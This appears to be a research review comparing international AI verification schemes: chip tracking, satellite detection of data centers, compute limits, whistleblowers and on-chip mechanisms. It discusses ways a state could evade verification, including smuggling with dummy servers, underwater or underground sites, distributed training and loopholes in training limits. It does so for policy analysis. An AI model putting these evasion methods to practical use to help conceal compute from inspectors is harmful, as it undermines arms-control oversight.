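Frontier training still depends on large numbers of specialized chips, which are physical objects, a point Lamberth and Scharre had made three years earlier. This contradicts the claim that nothing in AI is open to inspections or ceilings, since a limit on chips also limits chip time. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe chips as a chokepoint and want strict controls even on chips already sold, which would require knowing where those chips are.

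They could reply that denying chips and verifying a treaty are different tasks. The United States and its allies can stop a shipment at their own factories and ports, but a treaty needs checks inside China. The distinction is fair, and it means the chip count depends on access or good intelligence. But the smuggling cases are less damaging than they look. As Lamberth and Scharre note, controls on large-scale computing can tolerate some leaks, because a violator has to collect a lot of chips. A forbidden run on 2,900 H100s takes about 360 servers with eight chips each. A few diverted shipments wouldn't supply that many, though a steady flow over several years could.

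Dual use doesn't make counting ineffective either, as uranium shows. But a state has to move declared uranium or process it further to make a bomb, and both leave evidence, whereas a chip can start forbidden work where it stands. Counting chips therefore limits how much a state could train but doesn't reveal what it did train. To find that out, a Verifier needs the workload checks from the accounting schemes, and those checks have no nuclear precedent.

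The objection is strongest for finished models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and copies spread. Developers released open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 after 14 months and DALL·E after 15, according to Lamberth and Scharre, and Meta's LLaMA leaked online despite the company's attempts to limit access. Using a model for a legal brief or a phishing campaign leaves the inventory unchanged, so inspectors can't distinguish the two by counting chips.

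The count also becomes less useful over time. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. If the computing power needed for a frontier capability fell at that rate, a run that needs 2,900 H100s today would need 290 in about two and a half years. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chip chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years.

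The premise about one-sided compliance is a good argument against a treaty without verification. If China would cheat and the United States wouldn't, reliable checks would be worth more to the United States. Dodge and Hochberg describe Soviet and Russian compliance as extremely poor, whereas Baker found that the United States had mostly confirmed compliance under the three treaties with extensive verification. The exception was a banned missile, a violation the United States took about five years to raise publicly. Five years after that, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, by one official account. The United States then left the treaty, so verification had exposed the violation without ending it.

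A method of counting cannot make two governments want an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that aren't especially valuable, and both Washington and Beijing consider AI extremely valuable. The superpowers did cap their nuclear missiles, but Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that some of those agreements depended partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept parity or vulnerability.

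Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without any cap on their size. Both could keep developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing. This avoids the complaint that a treaty would slow the leader, and it relies on the part of AI development that is easiest to count. But the leader would still give up some of the advantage of surprise. The transparency-security tradeoff also remains, since a rival might learn how efficiently a laboratory trains its models from records detailed enough to reveal an undeclared run.

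The two governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear tests in 1963. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists had not set either number. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

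## The schemes compared layer by layer

The schemes described so far start from violations, large uses of computing power, agreements or weapons, so two of them can cover the same targets under different headings. The table below compares six of them across eight layers of the AI pipeline, from the building that houses the chips to the weapon that a model might control.

A layer can have one of three roles in a scheme:

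- **Target:** The Verifier has to establish a claim about this layer, either because an agreement could contain a rule about it or because the claim is one of the scheme's own goals.
- **Evidence only:** The Verifier examines this layer, but only to test a claim about a different one.
- **Not covered:** The scheme leaves this layer out or postpones it to future work.

A layer is marked "target" if anything in it is a target, even if other things in it are "evidence only". The entries describe what each scheme is meant to check, not whether the check would work.

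| Layer | Wasil and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and power | Target | Evidence only | Evidence only | Target | Target | Evidence only |
| Chips and their supply chain | Target | Target | Target | Target | Target | Target |
| Training workloads | Target | Target | Target | Target | Target | Target |
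| Data, code and algorithms | Target | Evidence only | Target | Target | Evidence only | Target |
| Model weights and properties | Evidence only | Target | Target | Target | Evidence only | Target |
| Inference and deployment | Not covered | Target | Target | Target | Evidence only | Target |
| People and institutions | Evidence only | Evidence only | Evidence only | Target | Evidence only | Evidence only |
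| Devices and weapons | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Target | Not covered | Not covered |

Reinhold's life-cycle scheme has no column because assigning its steps to these layers would be guesswork. A single step, such as development or use, can involve hardware, software and people at once.

### The hardest cells

The first row combines data centers, which are sometimes a verification target, with electricity, which never is. The targets in this row are all claims about facilities. Wasil and colleagues want to detect data centers that break limits on size, networking or location. Harack and colleagues consider deals that divide AI infrastructure between states. Koopmanschap and Barten count the search for hidden capacity as successful only when every facility above the threshold is known.

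All six schemes use electricity as evidence, but none has a rule about electricity itself. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of FLOP to see whether the site is larger than the agreement allows. They cite as a precedent a group of economists who used China's energy consumption to question its reported economic growth. Ansari mentions a proposal to use electricity data to confirm that a chip factory has shut down.

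Baker and colleagues also look at buildings, but they distinguish a cluster of chips from the data center that houses it. Their fourth subgoal is about hidden clusters. One of their supplementary methods, borrowed from nuclear inspections, is to check for secret rooms in a data center's design during construction. Inspectors would look for such rooms to find the chips inside, so the building serves as evidence of a hidden cluster.

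The chip cell for Wasil and colleagues could reasonably be marked "target" or not. Neither of the two violations they name is about chips. However, their factory inspectors would also check whether new chips comply with any agreed hardware rules, for example by taking a sample off the production line and looking for a required security feature. Compliance with those rules is a claim about chips, so the cell is marked "target".

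The model weights cell for Wasil and colleagues was harder to fill in. They have inspectors make sure that developers carry out model evaluations properly, but they later leave the verification of agreements about evaluations to future work. The second statement is more explicit, so the cell doesn't say "target". The weights are still evidence about a training run, because inspectors may read training transcripts, which can include saved copies of the weights.

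Baker and colleagues say their framework could verify, among other rules, a limit on frontier models specialized for military purposes. The Verifier would examine the models and their data rather than any weapons, for instance to see whether a developer had trained on weapons data. They also note that small models, which fall outside their scope, may be enough for many narrow military uses.

The column for Ansari required the most interpretation, because a list of mechanisms has no targets and a single mechanism can serve several layers. A trusted execution environment, the sealed-off part of a chip that runs only approved code, might prove that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a certain result, that a banned dataset played no part in training, or that a training run stayed below a compute limit. These claims concern a model, its data and a training workload respectively,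 so one entry in Ansari's list accounts for three cells in the table. Identity checks on cloud customers concern people, but their main purpose here is to find out who is getting large amounts of computing power, so the cell for people is marked "evidence only".

### Where all six schemes agree

Chips and training workloads are the only layers that all six schemes treat as targets. The agreement on chips is weaker, because Wasil and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten track chips mostly to learn what people could do with them. If "target" meant only things a treaty would restrict for their own sake, chips would count as evidence in those three columns, and training would be the only target all six schemes share.

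The schemes also disagree about which chips count, which the table doesn't show because both columns are marked "target". Koopmanschap and Barten cover specialized AI chips and leave consumer graphics cards to later research. Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful consumer cards are nearly as capable as specialized chips. Depending on its goals, an agreement might have to cover those cards too, or require manufacturers to limit the cards' capabilities. Exempting them would make an agreement much easier to implement, but would leave a significant share of AI work outside it.

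Training has a similar problem. Ansari lists four loopholes in training limits, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- A developer can improve an existing model with further training that stays below the limit.
- It can transfer abilities from a larger model to a new one.
- It can train a small model below the limit and then enlarge it.
- It can move the extra computation from training to inference.

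The fourth loophole moves the activity from training to inference, which is a different row of the table. Wasil and colleagues don't cover inference. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, a Verifier would look at inference only to confirm that a facility wasn't doing something forbidden. All the compute limits they collect from other proposals concern training or the speed of the hardware. A state could therefore comply with a training limit under either scheme and still get a more capable system by letting the model compute for longer on each answer.

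### Where only one scheme has a target

Only Harack and colleagues treat people and weapons as targets, and their column is marked "target" in every row. This is because they surveyed a broad range of agreements that states might want, including some they considered nearly impossible to verify, such as detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons.

In one of the six schemes, people become a verification target when an agreement restricts what a state's researchers may work on. The state would then have to show that it manages its researchers as agreed and that it has no others. The second claim is much harder to prove, because even complete records of the known staff can't show that no one is missing from them. In the other five schemes, people serve as sources of information, as inspectors or as a way to trace who has access to chips, but the claim being checked isn't about them.

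Weapons account for five of the six "not covered" cells, but they are less neglected than this suggests, because the table leaves out most of the arms-control literature. Mittelsteadt starts with the weapon and checks whether an AI could control it. The limits that Lamberth and Scharre suggest would create verification targets for computing hardware, near the top of the table, and for weapons, in the bottom row. Most of the newer schemes start with chips and don't extend to weapons.

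### Disagreements that mostly disappear

Scher and Thiergart have an appendix titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", while Wasil and colleagues count an unauthorized data center as one of only two violations. Most of the apparent conflict comes from confusing the target with the evidence. Scher and Thiergart want to locate computing power, and they argue that tracking the chip supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. In practice, they would monitor both chips and data centers. Wasil and colleagues would also track chips, through customs records, factory inspections and location signals.

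A real difference remains if an agreement limits the data centers themselves. Suppose a treaty allows at most 10,000 H100s at one site. A complete chip register without locations would show that a country owned 40,000, but not whether they were at four sites or one, so the Verifier would also have to find out where the chips were.

Harack and colleagues make data and algorithms targets, even though they say both are harder to govern than chips. This works because a rule can cover one layer while the evidence comes from another. Under a ban on certain virus data, for example, the data is the target, but the evidence comes from recording hardware in or around the chips.

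Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs as a layer that could in principle verify a whole agreement. Ansari's 20 mechanisms don't include whistleblowers, but Ansari set out to list hardware-level mechanisms, so the omission isn't a judgment that whistleblowers don't work. Both schemes treat people as sources of evidence about something else.

The schemes still disagree about inference after targets are separated from mechanisms. Some cover how a state runs its models, while others cover only how it trains them. Scher and Thiergart leave inference out of their three main goals, but they consider monitoring it critical for many other goals and describe a way to do it, so the table lists it as a target for them. A taxonomy can't settle whether a treaty should cover inference, because that depends on how dangerous governments believe existing models to be.

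### Counting eight proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten instead compared eight proposals by sorting the policies in them into three sub-problems: preventing escape from monitored facilities, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of new chips, and detecting hidden capacity. Each sub-problem has its own table, with policy categories as rows and the proposals as columns. A dot means a proposal includes at least one policy in that category.

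Four of the eight are verification studies: those by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. The other four, all from 2025, propose agreements with specific compute limits. They are the MIRI draft treaty, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

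Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that proposals focus more on preventing escape, while acquisition and hidden capacity "receive less attention". The dot counts support only part of this conclusion.

| Sub-problem | Categories of policy | Cells with a dot | Share filled | Proposals with at least one dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape | 15 | 56 of 120 | 47% | 8 of 8 |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | 11 | 34 of 88 | 39% | 8 of 8 |
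| Detecting hidden capacity | 8 | 30 of 64 | 47% | 6 of 8 |

For hidden capacity, the finding depends on the number of categories. It has about half as many as escape, but proposals use them just as often. The average hidden-capacity category appears in 3.8 of the eight proposals, compared with 3.7 for escape. The finding is better supported for acquisition, which has fewer categories than escape and an average of only 3.1 proposals per category.

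The number of categories is a weak measure of attention, because it depends on how finely someone divides the policies. Koopmanschap and Barten put visual and infrared satellite images in one category and aircraft in another, although they say that aircraft face much the same problem as satellites, since both see only the outside of a building. Merging satellites and aircraft would leave seven categories for hidden capacity, while splitting the two kinds of image would make nine. Inspectors may also have more options for a chip once they have found it, because they can then watch it, slow it down, limit its connections or switch it off.

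Some policies could also belong to a different sub-problem. The tables place challenge inspections under escape, but the MIRI draft treaty uses these short-notice visits to investigate suspicious sites, which might be undeclared. If challenge inspections counted as a way to detect hidden capacity, that sub-problem would have nine categories and 36 of 72 cells filled, or 50%. Escape would fall to 50 of 112, or 45%. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who have no dots for hidden capacity, would gain one.

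At least one dot seems to be missing. Wasil and colleagues have no dot for on-chip mechanisms, although one of their ten methods is chip-based reporting, which would use software built into the chip. Adding the dot brings the escape total to 57 and barely changes the comparison.

Separating the verification studies from the proposed agreements makes a much larger difference:

| Group | Escape | Acquisition | Hidden capacity |
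|---|---|---|---|
| Four verification studies | 29 of 60 (48%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Four proposed agreements | 27 of 60 (45%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 9 of 32 (28%) |

The verification studies fill a larger share of the cells for hidden capacity than for either of the other sub-problems, while the proposed agreements fill their smallest share there. Six of the agreements' nine dots come from the MIRI draft treaty and three from Miotti and colleagues. On this evidence, verification researchers give hidden capacity plenty of attention, and it is neglected mostly in the proposed agreements.

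Both Aguirre's proposal and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues would need some way to look for hidden sites with only about 2,900 H100s, which could do a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in 100 days. Aguirre would require licenses for runs above that level, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban them. Aguirre would also ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but a hidden site would need about 290,000 H100s to do a run of that size in the same time.

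Eight proposals are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Aaron Scher co-wrote three of them, which account for 18 of the 30 dots for hidden capacity. Without those three, the shares are 33% for escape, 29% for acquisition and 30% for hidden capacity. The order changes slightly, but the differences are too small to conclude much from.

A dot also looks the same whether a proposal covers a policy in a sentence or a chapter, so the tables only roughly measure how much attention each policy gets. The tables follow chips from the factory to the monitored facility, so a proposal could omit weapons entirely without leaving a gap in any of them.

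Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden capacity to decide whether verification succeeds, because inspectors who can't find it would monitor only the chips that a state chose to show them. But they also think that progress may be harder on this sub-problem than on the other two, and they recommend continued work on all three.

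## Disagreement over finding hidden chips and data centers

If a state signs an agreement but leaves 10,000 H100s out of its declaration, a Verifier could look for the building that houses them, or it could track chips from the factory and notice that 10,000 never reached a declared site. Researchers mostly agree that both methods would help, but they disagree about which is more reliable and how bad it would be if both failed.

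Wasil and colleagues treat an unauthorized data center as a violation in itself, and they are somewhat hopeful that infrared images can reveal one, because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips. Baker and colleagues define a cluster by who controls it rather than where it is, so a Verifier has to rule out both a secret building and thousands of chips scattered over many small ones.

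Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at finding hidden chips and data centers. Governments can switch off a known facility or halt the few factories that make new chips, but they have no such fallback for a site nobody has found. This comparison makes the other two sub-problems look a little easier than they are, since it assumes that governments would use those fallbacks.

### Chips or buildings

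Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips mainly because they think a state could probably hide the data centers that matter. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A state could also use power that no utility records, such as naval reactors. The US Navy alone has at least 100, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. If developers can train one model across many such sites, finding the largest data centers won't be enough.

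But chips are even easier to hide than buildings, and tracking works only for chips that someone recorded at the start. For chips already sold, a Verifier has to reconstruct years of sales or search for the sites. Baker and colleagues also see existing chips as a problem, though they think a Verifier could retroactively confirm the location and owner of many of them. Tracking can therefore replace the search only for chips made after tracking begins, and each year of delay adds to the chips a Verifier has to search for. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart wanted governments to follow the resale of H100s throughout 2025.

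They also argue that chips are closer to what an AI agreement regulates. In 2024, data centers used more than 80% of their electricity for work other than AI. If states had to declare every site above 5 megawatts, inspectors would face hundreds or thousands of mostly irrelevant buildings, some of them running classified government networks. This is a good reason not to inspect every data center, but it matters less in a search for hidden ones, because checking an irrelevant building takes an analyst some time without exposing anyone's secrets.

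Their last argument is that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory these chips use.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that after the initial sale, a few major distributors supply chips to a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. They think it may be impractical to track chips that belong to a foreign company unless its government cooperates.

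Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already left. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works. They also favor location checks based on chips' response times, but these reveal little while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship.

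The alleged smugglers had no government backing, as far as the case shows, and a state could carry out a more convincing deception. Searching for data centers could catch some of what chip tracking misses, but how much depends on what people can detect from outside the buildings.

### What public searches have found

The main public search for data centers is Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database the research institute builds from open sources. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their July 2026 paper, it covered facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the same data, gives that total in H100-equivalents sold through 2025, so it measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

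Coverage has since grown. The analysis put it at 26% for the end of March 2026, and the institute reported 44% across 86 sites in mid-September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page estimates 46% as of December 3, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

Researchers there usually start with news stories, company announcements or existing databases, and then study satellite images, building permits and company documents. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and saw that the buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The images confirmed the location, but the researchers already knew which county to search.

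None of these figures measures how well anyone could find a secret site, because the owners generally weren't hiding their sites, most of the sites are in the United States, and the researchers prioritize large ones. The rise from 15% to 46% shows mainly that more effort finds more sites. The missing 54% shouldn't be read as hidden capacity, since much of it may be in ordinary buildings that nobody has looked for. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

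Ownership is easier to trace than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a particular company. The researchers attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

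The limit holds only if known owners keep their chips where they say they do. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute*. If China suspected that one of them had lent chips to a secret government project, knowing who owned the chips would do little to reassure it. The United States, in turn, would learn least from sales records about chips that China makes and uses at home.

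Customs records can help estimate how many AI chips a country has. A database on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page combines them with domestic production data to estimate how chips are distributed among countries, much as Wasil and colleagues suggested governments could do. A Verifier could compare a country's estimated total with its declaration. But if the total was 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a 10% error would be 110,000, enough for a very large secret data center.

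### What shows from outside

The most direct test of satellite detection used a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings as data centers from satellite images. It recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate to about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

Four misses in a single study don't establish a physical limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognizing known data centers is easier than searching a country for unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the program mistakes another building for a data center. If a country had a million buildings to check and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false leads.

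Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a change at around 10 megawatts. The table summarizes Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for four sizes of facility.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large installation | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but can't be ruled out |
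| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Can't be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Satellites, aircraft and power records fail |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outside signs | Satellites, aircraft and power records fail |

A facility with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would be unusual. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

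Power records are ambiguous even at 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a steady load all day, as data centers do, and a state could generate its own electricity. Sales records and informants may still help with smaller sites, but these have fewer employees and leave less paperwork.

The cooling test also has a known exception. Epoch AI points out that standard Amazon data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Still, unlike Amazon, a state would be trying to hide its data center.

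A state could also put its data center underground or underwater, or disguise it as another kind of facility, which is partly why Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also describes satellite images as one of several methods.

Researchers have studied deliberate concealment very little. An exception is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which examines whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The site would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Submarine cables already carry more than that, and seawater would cool the chips well. A satellite would probably not detect the heat unless the water was shallow and calm.

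Repairs would be much harder. Meta's training run for one of its Llama 3 models, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. The largest capsule Microsoft tested drew 240 kilowatts, so a 150-megawatt site would need 625 capsules of that size.

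Building an underwater data center would also attract attention, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and analysts can follow their tracking signals. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised one on land. That is only partly reassuring, because those sites are easier to build and maintain. A smaller underwater site would also avoid some of the difficulties. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 2,900 H100s would need only about 17 capsules of the size Microsoft tested, and faults would occur about every 17 hours.

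### What a hidden site could do

Whether a Verifier needs to find 10,000 hidden H100s depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten examined four proposed agreements. The MIRI draft treaty has the lowest limit on training runs, at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would both ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and require licenses for runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

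If each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. They would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The table gives the times for other sites and limits.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
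| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 40 minutes | 7 hours | 1 month |

Under a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a Verifier could tolerate missing a single site with 10,000 H100s, because the chips would be obsolete before they finished a run that large. To finish within a year, the state would need about 79,000 H100s in one place, which would be difficult to hide.

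Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, missing the same site would be disastrous, and even 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit in a month. A site that small looks like a hotel from above, so the Verifier would have to rely on chip tracking and informants. Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, satellites might find a site that could exceed the limit in a month, but probably not one that would take ten months.

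The times in the table depend on the number format. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If a cheater achieved 40% of that, every time would halve, and 10,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in four years.

Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster, whatever it is running. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second and require licenses above 10<sup>17</sup>, while Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so the ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues would cover clusters of more than about 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest size that satellites reliably reveal. But their licensing rule would start at about 100 H100s, and satellites would not detect an unlicensed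 cluster in a shipping container.

### How the limits move

Better algorithms make small hidden sites more dangerous. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and they warn that automated AI research could speed this up. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over four years. A treaty meant to prevent that capability would have to lower its computing limit by the same factor. The hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then reach the capability in a month instead of eight years.

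This matters less if an agreement is only meant to monitor the most capable systems at any given time. Developers with far more chips can use the better algorithms too, so they may stay ahead of a small hidden site. Under a ban, however, lawful developers would stop improving their systems while the cheater continued to improve its own.

More efficient chips have a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. After four years, a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 65,000 H100s. The cheater would need new chips to benefit, so tracking chips from the factory would help even if nobody found the older ones.

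Distributed training weakens the case for relying on a high limit. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, 5,000 at each. If the split made training 30% slower, the sites together would still reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about a year. Each site would draw 6 megawatts, less than any data center that Clymer's program recognized.

Those 100,000 chips would be about 0.5% of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025, so chip tracking would have to be quite accurate to detect them. But more sites mean more staff, more deliveries and more chances for a mistake. If a Verifier had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

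## Disagreement over which kinds of evidence can stand alone

Once a Verifier has found a state's chips, it still has to learn what the state is using them for. It could rely on features built into the chips, on separate devices around them, or on people who know about the work. Researchers disagree about which of these could support an agreement if the others failed.

| | On-chip features | Off-chip devices | People |
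|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | One complete Baker layer, with severe security problems | Two complete Baker layers, less precise | Three complete Baker layers, ready soonest but of unclear reliability |
| Harack and colleagues | Existing features are useful, new ones slow and hard to trust | Could form a full system alone | Useful support, but unsuited to carry an agreement alone |
| Ansari | Most needed for treaties, least mature | No separate category | Mostly left out, apart from inspectors |

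### How many people a violation needs

Baker and colleagues start from the number of people who build a large model. They cite the long contributor lists for GPT-4 and Gemini and count 529 contributors to Meta's Llama 3. Even the shorter list of "core contributors" to GPT-4 has 85 names, and these lists probably leave out the staff of suppliers and data centers. Large teams help a Verifier only if the violation needs that many people and some of them are willing to talk.

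Harack and colleagues assume that a state will choose its accomplices carefully. It can hide the project from everyone in the whistleblower program, staff it with loyal people, and threaten them or their families in private. A Verifier can't show that none of this happened, because a state has many ways to influence its own employees. They therefore expect whistleblowers to be useful in academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects. Interviews could be enough when the stakes are low, but they think no state would accept interviews thorough enough for high-stakes cases, because staff might accidentally reveal other secrets.

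Both judgments can be right, because they describe different violations. Suppose each person involved has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99<sup>287</sup>, or about 94%. With 20 people, it is 18%. If careful selection cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, these probabilities fall to 25% and 2%. The rates are illustrative, but the results depend heavily on assumptions that a Verifier can't easily check.

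Automation lets smaller teams carry out violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that behavior, but that person would then know about the violation and might tell others.

The two reports also disagree about intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues count intelligence work as a complete layer in their taxonomy, and note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Harack and colleagues treat it mainly as a supplement, because a state can lose access to a rival's computers when the rival improves its security, and may keep a discovery quiet to protect the source. They note that every agreement controlling nuclear weapons before 1987 relied on each state's own monitoring. But those agreements limited things that satellites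 or sensors could detect, whereas most details of AI development can't be seen from outside.

Ansari set out to list hardware, and so makes no assumption about how many insiders a violation needs or how loyal they are. This affects the paper's account of what a hostile government could do. Ansari thinks such a government could open and alter individual chips in a specialized laboratory, but not thousands of them. The more serious threat is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run.

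Insiders are a partial defense against that. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals. On-chip features therefore look somewhat safer when insiders can also provide evidence, at least if the chip maker isn't helping its government cheat.

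### Ansari's readiness scale

Ansari lists seven mechanisms for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale adapted from the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use. A few have two ratings because a simple version is closer to ready than a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
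| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, location checks based on response times, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Compute meters in chips, training transcripts that a Verifier can check, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only after several governments sign a digital approval |

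The paper matches the mechanisms to domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own verification body, and voluntary rules for industry. A domestic regulator can do a lot with existing mechanisms, because cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and can suspend an account. A treaty needs mechanisms that work when a government doesn't cooperate, and Ansari finds these the least mature.

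Ansari's analysis bases treaty verification on six core mechanisms. Four of them require R&D: compute meters in chips, training transcripts, off-switches, and a sealed "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going into and out of an AI chip. The other two are physical inspections, which Ansari rates as deployable now, and supply-chain controls, which are partly deployable. The mechanisms that would show what a chip computed therefore still need R&D, while those that count and locate chips are at least partly deployable.

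Compute meters show how far a design can be from a usable product. One proposal would scatter 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But when Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had made such a chip or tested it against physical attacks. The H100's existing operation counters are cheaper to adapt, but they were built for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

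Estimates by Onni Aarne and colleagues for developing on-chip mechanisms and spreading them widely add up to five and a half to eight years. If work had started in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Chip manufacturing is concentrated enough that a few governments can demand new features, and Ansari expects this to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. On the pessimistic view, only fast development would finish in time.

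The ratings are based on one author's reading of published work, without a formal survey of experts. When sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari used the more cautious rating, which may make the gap look wider than it is.

### Months or years

Off-chip devices work with existing chips, and Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy them much faster, perhaps with "as little as several months of focused efforts". A complete system for checking computations in data centers would still take a few years.

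Baker and colleagues also prefer off-chip devices for existing hardware but expect more difficulty. A precise system might need a sensor or network tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

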